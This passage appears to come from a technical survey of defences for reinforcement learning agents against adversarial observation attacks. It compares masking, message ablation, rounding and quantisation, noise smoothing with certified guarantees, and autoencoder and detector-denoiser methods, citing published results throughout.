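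A recurrent network reads the steps in order and turns each into a short code. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how related quantities vary together, then captures similarities between steps and between whole games. The final layer predicts a win or a loss from a weighted sum over the time steps, and the steps with large weights are the critical ones. The method needs only the recorded states, actions and results, so it works without access to the runner's network.

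Guo and colleagues applied this to a runner facing an adversarial blocker that deliberately falls to the ground. In a game the runner lost, the steps where the blocker did this had the largest weights, while similar behaviour in a game the runner won had much smaller ones. They guessed that the runner would be less distracted if it did not see the fall, so they hid the blocker from it at the critical steps of the lost games.

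The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points, averaged over three runs. Guo and colleagues also chose the steps with four other explanation methods:

| Method for choosing the steps | Gain in the runner's win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Rudder | 8.5 |
| Saliency | 12.7 |
| Rationale network | 25.4 |
| Attention | 25.1 |
| EDGE | 35.3 |

The supplement to *EDGE* gives p-values between 0.001 and 0.008 for the differences between EDGE and the alternatives. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the ranking is less secure than those values suggest. Still, all five methods helped, so blinding at roughly the right time seems useful even when the choice of steps is imperfect.

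The gain is well under half of the 85 points from the permanent mask, although the two experiments may not have used the same adversary. The trade-off depends on how the partly blinded runner does against normal blockers, but the published gains are all against the adversary. Selective blinding would have a lower break-even point than the permanent mask if it reduced the runner's results against normal blockers by less than about 13 points (35.3 × 31/85). That seems quite possible, since the runner sees its opponent for the rest of the game.

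EDGE also requires more knowledge of the attack than a permanent mask does, because the designer needs recordings of games lost to the adversary to decide when to blind the runner. In its main form, EDGE learns one set of weights for all games, with each weight tied to a time step. If the blinding follows such a schedule, an adversary that falls earlier or later than usual could avoid it.

### Hiding random subsets of messages

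Masking a fixed part of the observation works only if the designer knows which part the adversary controls. Agents in a team that exchange messages may know only that some of the messages could be false. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) therefore hide many different subsets of the messages and compare the resulting actions, a method they call the ablated message ensemble (AME). They are a different group from the Sun and Zheng who track beliefs.

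In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages at every step. The adversary may rewrite up to C of them in any way it likes, and the receiver does not know which. AME has a training stage and a defending stage:

1. During training, with no adversary present, the agent sees its own observations and a random selection of k messages. It learns a base policy that acts on those k alone.
2. In use, the agent runs the base policy on every possible set of k messages, which gives one proposed action per set.
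3. If the actions are discrete, such as moves in eight directions, the agent takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each component.

The agent trains on partial sets of messages, so it learns to act without the missing ones and never needs a fill value for them.

Suppose there are nine messages, two of them corrupted, and k = 2. Of the 36 possible pairs, 21 contain only honest messages and 15 contain at least one corrupted message. If an action gets 16 votes or more, at least one honest pair must have proposed it. In general, when actions are discrete and the winning action has more votes than there are contaminated sets, the base policy is guaranteed to have chosen that action on some set of honest messages. If this holds at every step, the agent's total reward is at least the lowest the base policy could earn without an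 attack, over all the ways of drawing its messages. That lowest reward may be poor, so the guarantee is most useful when the honest messages tend to agree.

For continuous actions, the honest sets must outnumber the contaminated ones. Each component of the median then lies between two values produced by honest sets. If honest sets produce speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, the agent will choose a speed in that range. But if some honest sets produce a swerve to the left of an obstacle and others a swerve to the right, the median could steer straight at it. Sun, Zheng and colleagues recognise that actions inside the range can be unsafe, and their reward guarantee for this case subtracts a penalty that grows with how much the outcomes of those actions differ.

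They describe AME as tolerating any number of corrupted messages below half, C < (N − 1)/2. An agent reaches that limit only by reading one message at a time. Applying their condition for continuous actions to nine messages gives:

| Messages read together (k) | Possible sets | Corrupted messages tolerated | Share of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 2 | 36 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 84 | 1 | 11% |
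| 4 | 126 | 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 126 | 0 | 0% |

With a larger k, the agent combines more information, and in the experiments it earned more reward when nobody attacked. But each corrupted message then appears in a larger share of the sets. Sun, Zheng and colleagues recommend the largest k that still covers the expected number of corrupted messages. They used k = 2, which covers two corrupted messages out of eight or nine.

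They tested AME in a foraging game with nine agents and a stock-management task with ten. The strongest attacker used reinforcement learning to find which false messages would reduce the victim's reward most. With one or two corrupted messages, AME got about as much reward as it did with none. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, it still did better than both an undefended agent and one with adversarial training. Under strong attacks, those two sometimes got less reward than an agent that received no messages, which is another example of the masked runner's paradox.

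The vote adds computation. With nine messages and k = 2, the agent must run its policy 36 times per decision. For larger teams, the agent can vote over a random sample of the sets, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. In the foraging game, using even one random pair per decision was much more robust than using no defence. With two of eight messages corrupted, a random pair avoids both 54% of the time (15 pairs out of 28).

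AME relies on different honest messages supporting similar decisions. When only one teammate has seen the food, its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 may outvote it. The agent can't tell from the vote whether a message that disagrees with the rest is honest or false. Yu, Qiu and Yao (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning With Active Defense*, argue that treating all messages equally makes it hard to balance performance and robustness. Their agents judge each message, much as a detector would, and give less influence to those that might be harmful.

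## Rounding the observation or adding noise to it

A mask does not help against an adversary who can change every input slightly. The designer can instead obscure small differences throughout the observation by rounding it or adding noise. Rounding moves each value to the nearest of a few levels, and noise makes a small change hard to distinguish from random variation. The designer chooses the rounding step or the noise level based on how much the adversary is assumed to be able to change each input.

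### Rounding to eight levels

Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and the cleaning function rounds it to the nearest of eight levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. This is called bit-depth reduction, because eight levels need only three bits. The adversary can change each input by at most 0.02 (an ℓ∞ bound).

Seven boundaries lie midway between neighbouring levels. The adversary can push a value across a boundary only if the value is within 0.02 of it, so the vulnerable zones cover 7 × 0.04 = 0.28 of the range. If the values are evenly spread, rounding removes the attack for 72% of them. Each of the other 28% can jump by 1/7, or about 0.14, seven times the budget.

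When an observation has many inputs, all of them are rarely safe at once. If the inputs are independent and evenly spread, and each has a 72% chance of being safe, then all of them are safe in about 27% of observations with four inputs (0.72⁴) and 0.4% of observations with 17.

When values are evenly spread, rounding doesn't reduce the average change an attacker can make. An attacker who wants to raise the inputs can change only the values just below a rounding boundary, 14% of the total. Each of these rises by 1/7, so the average rise is 0.14 × 1/7 = 0.02, the same as without rounding. Using fewer levels makes the jumps rarer but proportionally larger, so the average stays the same. Any benefit must come from something else, such as values that cluster away from the boundaries, as they can in a game drawn in a few flat shades, or a policy that has learned to cope with jumps of one step.

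Rounding also removes real differences. Joint readings of 0.37 and 0.49 both become 3/7, although they differ by six times the budget. A slowly moving object appears to stand still and then jump.

### Learning where to put the levels

A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) studied rounding in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, whose method is called TIRL, and in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*. Both papers adapt Zhang and colleagues' bound on the damage an attack can do. Let f be the transformation used in training and g the one used after deployment. For a smooth policy with a fixed amount of randomness in its actions, the best possible attack lowers the return by at most a constant times the largest distance between f(s) and g(s̃), where s̃ is any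 observation within the attacker's budget of s.

TIRL draws two design principles from this bound:

- *Bounded transformation.* Use the same transformation in training and in deployment, and choose it so that s and s̃ end up close together. The policy learns from transformed inputs and never needs the originals.
- *Autoencoder-style denoising.* Train the policy on ordinary observations, then try to rebuild s from s̃ after deployment.

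Taken literally, the bound doesn't show that rounding helps. It depends on the worst state, where every value is next to a rounding boundary and can jump a full step, so a step larger than ε makes the bound worse. Better evidence comes from experiments on three simulated robots, in which the KAIST group compared how far attacks moved the rounded input with how much return the agent lost and found rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.99.

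Bit-depth reduction spaces its levels evenly, whereas vector quantisation replaces each observation with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. TIRL learns the codebook with K-means, which groups the observed states around K centres chosen to keep the squared distances small. Each entry is a complete state, so the codebooks are large, with 100,000 to 500,000 entries. TIRL updates the codebook during training, because the agent visits new states as it improves, and keeps it fixed afterwards. Only the policy receives the quantised state, while the networks that estimate values during training receive the original.

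*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations* instead gives each input its own short codebook, with 8 or 16 levels for robots and 4 for Atari games. The levels move towards the values that occur. Since an agent early in training visits different states from a trained one, the method updates the levels slowly at first and faster as the agent's estimated values rise. Fewer levels gave more robustness, and 32 gave little protection, but too few lowered the clean return.

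### Results with and without an attack

The TIRL experiments use simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table gives the returns for three of these robots under PA-AD, a learned attack and the strongest of the five tested. The "unaware" attacker has access to the policy but not the cleaning function, and the "aware" attacker has access to both.

| Robot | Cleaning | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
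|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | None | 6859 | −962 | −962 |
| Ant | Even rounding | 6543 | 899 | 719 |
| Ant | Codebook | 4785 | 4569 | 4103 |
| Ant | Autoencoder | 6002 | 1384 | −154 |
| Hopper | None | 3476 | 1028 | 1028 |
| Hopper | Even rounding | 3516 | 1774 | 1521 |
| Hopper | Codebook | 3253 | 2997 | 2634 |
| Hopper | Autoencoder | 3195 | 1499 | 1176 |
| Walker2d | None | 6242 | 1782 | 1782 |
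| Walker2d | Even rounding | 6266 | 5968 | 4019 |
| Walker2d | Codebook | 5455 | 5211 | 5193 |
| Walker2d | Autoencoder | 6211 | 3280 | 3011 |

The codebook protects best against the aware attacker on all three robots, but it reduces the clean return by 30% on Ant, 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper. Rounding to evenly spaced values reduces the clean return by at most 5%, but its protection varies widely. The size of the step may partly explain this variation. On Ant the step is 0.05 and the adversary's budget is 0.15, so the adversary can move every value by three steps. The step is twice the budget on both Walker2d and Hopper, but rounding helped much less on Hopper.

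The autoencoder keeps more of the clean return than the codebook does on Ant and Walker2d. It helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but most of that benefit disappears once the attacker does. The KAIST group attribute this to the autoencoder being a neural network, whose gradients the attacker can use to get past it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so it is harder to attack by the same method, though this alone doesn't make it robust.

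TIRL's main result is that the codebook improves on the undefended agent by 55% against unaware attackers and by 50% against aware ones. Those averages mix the clean return with the attacked returns, so they understate both how much return the codebook loses without an attack and how much it preserves under one. Averaged the same way over these three robots, the codebook scored 4216 and the robust training method of Zhang and colleagues scored 4196. The codebook needs no attacked samples in training, but it doubled the training time on Ant, from 5.3 to 10.5 hours per million steps. Even rounding added about six minutes.

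Coarse rounding barely lowered scores in Atari games. With four learned levels per pixel, the KAIST group's agent scored 33.5 in Freeway without an attack, against 33.9 for the ordinary agent. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 5/255, it scored 28.1 and the ordinary agent scored 0. Four evenly spaced levels did almost as well under the same attack, scoring 27.8.

In Pong, the agent with learned levels scored 20.4 at 5/255 and −20.3 at 10/255. The score may have collapsed so suddenly because most of a Pong frame has the same shade. Rounding protects all of those pixels while the budget is smaller than their distance to a boundary, and none of them once it is larger. Combining the learned levels with RADIAL's robust training gave a perfect 21 at 10/255, where RADIAL alone scored −20.8.

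### Adding noise to get a guarantee

None of these results rules out a stronger attack. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a guarantee against every attack within a budget. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input of each new frame before the policy acts. If the noise is large compared with the tampering, a tampered frame looks much like a clean frame with slightly different noise.

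The budget B limits the total ℓ2 size of the adversary's changes over the whole episode, which is the square root of the sum of the squared ℓ2 sizes of the changes to each frame. The adversary alters each frame once, when it arrives, and can base each change on everything that has happened so far. It can spread the budget over many frames or use it all on one crucial frame.

Let p be the probability that the noisy agent succeeds when nobody attacks it. Success can mean any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, such as winning or scoring more than 100. The theorem then guarantees:

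Pr(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If 90% of noisy episodes succeed and the budget equals the noise level, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) = 0.61. At least 61% of episodes will succeed whatever the adversary does. Other cases work out as follows:

| Success without an attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ | B = 2σ |
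|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% | 44% | 12% |

The hard part of the proof is handling an adversary that adapts. The agent's actions reveal something about the noise it received, and the adversary can use this when choosing its next change. Kumar and colleagues show that, even so, in the worst case the adversary uses its whole budget on one input of the first frame. The agent then succeeds if the noise on this input stays below a threshold, σΦ⁻¹(p). Shifting the input by B lowers the probability of this to the value in the theorem. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which this worst case occurs, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the game.

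To guarantee an average return, they apply the theorem at every possible score and combine the results. They estimate the probabilities from 10,000 noisy episodes and allow for sampling error, which gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence. The bound applies to the average over many episodes, so any single episode can still go badly.

### What the guarantee covers

In Cartpole and a one-point version of Pong, the guaranteed average score was higher than the score undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. For a full 21-point game of Pong, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. The worst case assumes that one change can affect all later rewards, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next one. The adversary therefore needs a larger budget to do the same damage in a longer game, which the formula does not account for.

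The attacks covered by the guarantee are also smaller than the noise level might suggest, because σ describes the noise in each pixel, while B limits the attack over the whole episode. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) used noise levels of 0.05 and 0.1 in Pong, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.1, the noise in a single 84×84 frame has a typical ℓ2 size of 0.1 × 84 = 8.4. A budget of B = σ for the whole episode is 84 times smaller than the noise in that one frame.

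Changing every pixel of one frame by 1/255 takes an ℓ2 budget of 0.33. Doing this at each of the roughly 100 steps of a one-point game takes 3.3, which is 33 times the noise level, and the guaranteed win rate is then practically zero. The agent might still play well against this ordinary ℓ∞ attack, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Kumar and colleagues found that their smoothed agents scored well above the guarantee under attack, but could not tell whether the guarantee was too pessimistic or their attack too weak.

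### The cost of noise

The formula uses B and σ only as the ratio B/σ, so doubling the noise doubles the budget the agent can tolerate for the same p. But stronger noise hides more of the observation, so p falls. In the example above, p was 90% and the guarantee 61%. Doubling σ while B stays the same raises the guarantee to 78% if the agent still succeeds in 90% of episodes. If its success rate drops to 78%, the guarantee is 61% again, so the agent succeeds 12 percentage points less often without an attack and has no better guarantee at that budget. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports experiments in which more noise made policies more robust, but too much lowered the reward.

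Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, measured how much adding noise lowers an agent's returns in three Atari games. They scaled the returns so that the ordinary agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), scores 1 without an attack. The attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and accounts for the noise when used against the noisy agents.

| Agent | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 |
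| Ordinary DQN with noise | 0.424 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary DQN with noise and a denoiser | 0.989 | 0.377 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.210 |
| RADIAL with noise | 0.310 | 0.240 |
| RADIAL with noise and a denoiser | 0.929 | 0.735 |

Noise alone removed more than half of the clean return and gave almost no protection. Sun, Gao and Weng present this as a failure of earlier smoothed agents, including those of Kumar and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair because the noisy agents in Sun, Gao and Weng's table trained without noise, while Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training. The figure of 0.424 is better read as evidence against adding noise to an agent that trained without it.

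Their remedy is a network that removes the noise before the policy acts. They train it to reconstruct the clean frame and to preserve the policy's value estimates. The agent then cleans many noisy copies of each frame and takes the action that wins the most votes. This gives a separate guarantee for each step. If the winning action has a share q₁ of the votes and the runner-up q₂, no change to the frame with an ℓ2 size below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) can alter the choice. With shares of 90% and 10%, the limit is 1.28σ. (In practice, the agent estimates the shares from a sample, so it has to allow for sampling error here too.)

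Wang and colleagues instead train the policy to tolerate noise. An attack on a noisy agent succeeds when it closes the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so their method, CAMP, widens this gap during training. Widening the gap alone made the network overestimate its values, so they also train a second network in the ordinary way and have the first imitate its choices.

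In a version of Cartpole with five stacked frames, CAMP doubled the guaranteed return at σ = 0.4 for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains in Atari games were smaller, and training took about twice as long in Pong and Freeway. CAMP works only with discrete actions.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tests policies that guide several agents along routes to their goals. Adding noise with σ = 0.10 lowered the clean success rate to about 65% for every policy tested, so the researchers deploy the policy without noise. They use the guarantee only to check how smoothly the policy responds to small changes, and acknowledge that it covers the noisy policy but not the deployed one.

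## Rebuilding the observation with an autoencoder

The denoiser of Sun, Gao and Weng removes noise that the agent has added. A similar network can target the adversary's changes directly. An autoencoder has an encoder f, which turns an observation into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder g, which turns the code back into an observation. It is trained to make the squared error ‖s − g(f(s))‖² small on observations that the agent normally meets. To clean an observation s̃, the autoencoder reconstructs it, and the policy receives g(f(s̃)) instead of s̃.

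### Why a compressed code drops noise

A stack of four Pong frames has 28,224 pixels. The positions of one ball and two paddles determine almost all of them, so a short code can describe any ordinary stack. If the code has k numbers, the decoder can produce only a k-dimensional family of images, and random speckle mostly lies outside that family.

If the family is flat, as it is for a linear projection, a code of k numbers keeps on average k/d of the squared length of random noise spread over d inputs. With d = 28,224 and k = 3,136, a ninth of the squared length remains, or about a third of the length. With k = 10, about 2% of the length remains. A neural network's family is curved, so these figures are only a rough guide.

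An adversary's changes aren't random, though. If the adversary moves the ball, the result is still an ordinary stack of frames, and a good autoencoder will accurately reconstruct the ball's false position.

A denoising autoencoder adds a second mechanism by training the network to turn disturbed observations back into clean ones. The squared error is lowest when the output is the average of all the clean observations that could have produced the input, weighted by their probabilities. The network therefore removes the kind of disturbance used in training, even if the code is not very short. But if the ball is equally likely to be in either of two places, the average shows two balls at half brightness.

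Squared error also weights every pixel equally, whether or not it matters for the next action. Suppose again that the ball covers four pixels, each 0.5 brighter than the background. Leaving the ball out of all four frames adds 16 × 0.5² = 4 to the error, the same amount as getting every pixel wrong by 0.012, or about three grey levels. An autoencoder with a small code may therefore reach a lower training error by matching the background shade than by reproducing the ball.

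### In front of a finished policy

The simplest arrangement puts the autoencoder in front of a policy that is already trained. Aiken and Kim proposed this in 2018 in *Ignore the noise*, a one-page lightning talk. The autoencoder tries to reconstruct the original image from each adversarial one and passes the result to the agent's network. The abstract describes the threat and the idea but reports no results.

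Mohan and colleagues later tested the arrangement on its own, as one of the three filters in their simulated highway driver. Their autoencoder expands an observation of 25 numbers to 128, reduces those to a code of 64, and then reverses the process. Because the code is more than twice as wide as the observation, the network does not have to discard any information. The training data contains only clean observations, so a network that copied its input exactly would get a perfect training score, but it would also pass any attack straight to the policy.

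| Task | Cleaning under attack | Mean reward | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | None | 5.87 | 0.50 |
| Highway | Random noise | 6.57 | 0.25 |
| Highway | Autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 |
| Merge | None | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Merge | Random noise | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| Merge | Autoencoder | 7.83 | 0.39 |

The autoencoder roughly halved the collision rate, but so did adding random noise, so there is little reason to think that learning the structure of the observations helped. A code of fewer than 25 numbers would have been a better test of whether compression helps.

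Placing the autoencoder in front of the policy has two other drawbacks. The policy trained on real observations but receives rebuilt ones, which differ slightly even when nobody attacks. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can compute gradients through it, a weakness the KAIST group saw in its own autoencoder.

### One encoder for the policy and the autoencoder

Ohashi and colleagues built the autoencoder into the agent and trained the two together. Their simpler design, DQAE, is a deep Q-network regularised with an autoencoder. Its single encoder feeds two networks, called heads.

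The encoder has the same three convolutional layers as an ordinary Atari agent. In the standard layout, they reduce the 28,224 brightness values to 3,136 numbers, the one-ninth ratio used in the calculation above. The Q head has a layer of 512 units and then the usual output for each action. The other head is a decoder that mirrors the encoder and rebuilds the image.

The two heads train on different inputs. The Q head works from the clean observation s. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives at s′, the head's loss is:

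L_DQN = (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

This is the ordinary loss for a deep Q-network. The decoder works from an attacked copy of the observation, s_adv, and its loss is the distance from the clean original:

L_AE = ‖s − g(f(s_adv))‖²

Ohashi and colleagues create the attacked copy with the ℓ2 version of the fast gradient method:

s_adv = s + 0.05 × ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂

Here J is low when the network strongly prefers its current best action, so following the gradient of J weakens that preference. The gradient is divided by its length and multiplied by 0.05, so every attack has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05. The combined loss is L_DQN + 10 L_AE. Because both heads use the same code, Ohashi and colleagues expected training to make the code useful for estimating returns and insensitive to attacks.

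The sizes of the terms suggest that this pressure is weak. A decoder that copied the attacked observation exactly would have a reconstruction loss of only 0.05² = 0.0025. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a decoder that removed the attack completely but got every pixel wrong by one grey level would have a loss of 0.43, more than 170 times as large. Unless the network magnifies the attack, L_AE mostly rewards ordinary reconstruction accuracy and gives little reward for removing the adversary's changes.

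### A head that predicts the worst case

DQAE's attack targets whatever action the agent currently prefers. Early in training that action is often a poor one, so learning to preserve it isn't very useful. Ohashi and colleagues therefore added a third head, the W-network, and called the result DQWAE. This head estimates what an action is worth if the agent follows it with the worst possible next action:

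L_DWN = (r + γ minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − W(s, a))²

The target for W is the same as the target for Q, except that it uses a minimum instead of a maximum. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state whose three actions are worth 5, 4 and −10. With γ = 0.99, the target for Q is 4.95 and the target for W is −9.9. W is therefore low for actions that lead to a state where one mistake would be disastrous.

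DQWAE also creates its attacks from the W-network instead of the Q head. Ohashi and colleagues describe the resulting noise as encouraging the policy to choose the worst action. (With the signs as printed, the gradient step lowers the worst action's W-value relative to the others, which seems to be the opposite. Anyone rebuilding the method should check this step.)

The full loss is:

L = L_DQN + 10 L_AE + 1 L_DWN

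Each training update has five steps:

1. Draw a stored transition (s, a, r, s′) from the agent's memory and compute the Q head's loss.
2. Draw another transition independently and compute the W-network's loss.
3. Use the W-network's outputs to compute J.
4. Follow the gradient of J to create an attacked observation of the chosen size.
5. Pass it through the encoder and decoder, and compute the reconstruction loss.

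The program adds up the losses over a small batch of transitions and adjusts the encoder and all the heads to reduce the total. Slowly updated copies of the network supply the targets and the attack gradients, which keeps training stable.

Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the Q head never learns directly from attacked observations. They affect it only when the reconstruction loss changes the encoder.

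### Seven games and a driving simulation

Ohashi and colleagues tested five agents on Breakout, Pong, Boxing, Chopper Command, Star Gunner, Qbert and Robotank. The agents were DQAE, DQWAE, an ordinary DQN, a DQAE whose decoder learned from random noise, and a double DQN that faced gradient attacks while it explored. They set the random noise to 0.5, ten times the size of the adversarial noise, because weaker random noise had too little effect in early trials.

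Each agent had five training runs of 10 million steps in each game. The score at each noise strength was an average over 10 test games. The tests used random noise, white-box attacks with access to the agent's network, and black-box attacks built on a different network, either an ordinary DQN or one from a separate run of the same method.

DQAE did not differ significantly from the ordinary DQN, or from the DQAE trained with random noise, under any of the three kinds of noise. DQWAE was consistently more robust than the others, especially in Chopper Command and Star Gunner.

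DQWAE also had the highest score in six of the seven games when nobody attacked. In Star Gunner, it scored almost twice as much as the other agents. In Pong, the seventh game, every agent except the double DQN reached the maximum of 21. The double DQN did worse than the ordinary DQN in several games without an attack, which Ohashi and colleagues attribute to the attacks that disturbed its exploration. They suspect that DQWAE helps most in difficult games, since an ordinary DQN already comes close to the best possible score in Pong, Boxing and Breakout.

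The plain autoencoder did better in the driving simulation. A car had to avoid bright pedestrians and could ignore dark moving objects. Its input was four stacked 84×84 frames from a camera at the top rear of the car, and it could go straight or steer 9 degrees to either side. It earned a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps, and the episode ended early if it hit a pedestrian or left the road.

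After five runs of 520,000 steps per method, DQAE and DQWAE were more robust than the ordinary DQN and also drove better without noise. The two autoencoder methods handled random noise equally well, and DQWAE did slightly better against white-box attacks. In one dangerous scene, an attack of size 0.09 changed the ordinary agent's code and sharply lowered its estimated values. DQWAE's code changed less, and it still chose a good action.

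It is hard to say how much of DQWAE's gain comes from rebuilding images, because none of the reported agents has the W-network without the decoder. Learning to predict worst-case values might improve the encoder by itself. But Ohashi and colleagues mention, without showing the data, that the improvement in learning did not appear when they gave DQWAE random noise. DQWAE would still have had its W-network in that test, so the adversarial images seem to matter, and they enter the loss only through the decoder. The gain may depend on both the W-network and the decoder.

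### No cleaned image at run time

After training, the agent discards the decoder and the W-network. It passes the observation through the encoder to the Q head and acts on the result, as an ordinary DQN does. DQWAE therefore adds computation only during training.

Standen and colleagues class DQWAE as input alteration, which is misleading because the policy never receives a rebuilt observation. DQWAE trains the policy's first layers on an extra task and has no separate cleaning function g. On Atari, adding the autoencoder alone gave no significant gain. The survey also classes DQWAE as adversarial training, which describes it better, and Ohashi and colleagues themselves call the method regularisation.

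Because DQWAE's encoder is shared with the agent and trained with it, an owner can't add DQWAE to a finished agent, as they could with Aiken and Kim's arrangement. But training the encoder on the Q loss encourages it to keep a small ball that squared error alone might lose, and a test with the ball erased from Breakout suggests that DQWAE does keep it. DQWAE also has no separate filter to bypass, so a white-box attack on the agent already attacks everything the defence uses. Ohashi and colleagues tested only the fast gradient method, however, and not stronger, iterative attacks.

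Other researchers train the policy to act consistently when its observations change, without rebuilding those observations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes this line of work, which follows Zhang and colleagues.

### Rebuilding only what a detector flags

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds an observation only when a detector flags it. The method is not detector-free, but it shows what detector-free defences give up by cleaning every observation.

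They keep the finished policy and add two networks with the same design, a variational autoencoder with gated recurrent units (GRU-VAE). At each step:

1. A recurrent layer reads the new observation and combines it with a running summary of earlier ones.
2. Two further layers turn the result into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution.
3. The network draws a random code from that distribution.
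4. A recurrent decoder turns the code into an observation.

Training balances accurate rebuilding against a penalty for codes far from a reference distribution. Most variational autoencoders fix the centre of this distribution at zero. Here the centre depends on what the agent has observed, so it can change over the course of a robot's stride.

The detector learns to reproduce normal observations. After training, it raises an alarm if any single input differs from its rebuilt value by more than a threshold. The denoiser learns to produce the clean observation from a clean or an attacked one. The policy acts on the denoiser's output if there is an alarm and on the original observation otherwise.

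The denoiser needs attacked observations for training, but letting an attacked robot fall over repeatedly would be dangerous outside a simulator, so Xiong and colleagues record the policy in normal operation and compute attacks on the recordings. They used 10,000 to 20,000 recordings per robot, each with 1,000 observations. An optional term in the denoiser's loss penalises any difference between the policy's action on the cleaned attacked observation and its action on the cleaned original.

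They tested five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by TD3, which always picks the same action for a given observation, and one trained by PPO, which chooses with some randomness. There were four attacks:

- The opposite attack changes the policy's action as much as possible.
- The Q-function attack leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated value.
- The optimal attack uses a second agent that has learned to minimise the robot's return.
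- The enchanting attack plans a harmful sequence of actions and steers the policy towards it.

All four attacks occur only when the robot's expected future return is low, for example when it is about to fall. The denoiser was trained only on the opposite and Q-function attacks. The table gives the lowest return under any of the four attacks when the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

| Robot and policy | Defended, no attack (share of original) | Undefended, worst attack | Defended, worst attack |
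|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3506 (97%) | 267 | 2219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3201 (100%) | 217 | 2615 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4712 (100%) | 187 | 4005 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3980 (99%) | −38 | 1393 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8935 (91%) | 1017 | 8174 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7634 (95%) | 274 | 3765 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5804 (100%) | −893 | 2137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5538 (97%) | −351 | 1042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5438 (98%) | 420 | 4042 |
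| Humanoid, PPO | 4429 (97%) | 396 | 1695 |

The defence helped in every case, including against the two attacks not used to train the denoiser, but how much return it recovered varied widely. Under the worst attack, TD3 on HalfCheetah kept 91% of the return it earned with the defence and no attack, while PPO on Ant kept only 19%.

Xiong and colleagues also compared their defence with ATLA, which trains a policy against a learned attacker. Their defence had the higher average return under attack in 6 of 10 comparisons and the higher worst-case return in 5. Most of these better results came with TD3 policies. With PPO policies, the defence had a higher average return than ATLA for two of the five robots and a higher worst-case return for one. The TD3 policies also earned more than the PPO policies without an attack, so part of their advantage over ATLA may come from the policies themselves.

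### What detection saves

On clean observations, every detector was right at least 95% of the time, so the policy acted on the original observation at least that often. Eight of the 10 policies kept at least 97% of their clean return. The KAIST group's autoencoder, which rebuilt every observation, lowered Ant's clean return by 12%, while Xiong and colleagues' method lowered it by at most 3%. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different policies. Xiong and colleagues did not report the clean return when their own denoiser runs at every step, which would directly measure how much clean return the detector preserves.

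Rebuilding an observation loses detail. Under the opposite attack, the denoiser's average error per input was between 15% and 41% of the largest change the adversary could make. The TD3 agent on HalfCheetah lost 9% of its clean return even though its detector wrongly flagged at most one observation in 20. If that loss isn't due to chance, a few unnecessary repairs can noticeably reduce the return.

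Xiong and colleagues set the alarm threshold to miss almost no attacks, and accepted some false alarms in return. For Hopper with PPO under the opposite attack, the detector missed almost no attacks, but its F1 score of 0.82 implies that about three in ten alarms were false. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A false alarm is less harmful here than in a system that shuts down when an alarm sounds, because the denoiser has also learned to handle clean observations.

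Like the KAIST group, they bound the agent's loss of return by a constant times the largest cleaning error. This bound is a reason to make the denoiser more accurate, but the experiments measure its average error, which is a poor guide to its largest. The bound also assumes that the policy acts on the denoiser's output, so it doesn't cover an attack that the detector misses.

### Attacking the detector and denoiser together

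A missed attack reaches the policy with no cleaning at all. The defended agent acts in one of two ways:

- alarm: a = π(den(s̃))
- no alarm: a = π(s̃)

An attacker who knows the defence can look for a change that triggers the detector but still misleads the policy after denoising, or one that stays below the detection threshold and misleads the undefended policy. If the denoiser is always active, only changes that still work after denoising can succeed. The low miss rates above don't show how dangerous undetected changes could be, because they come from attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector.

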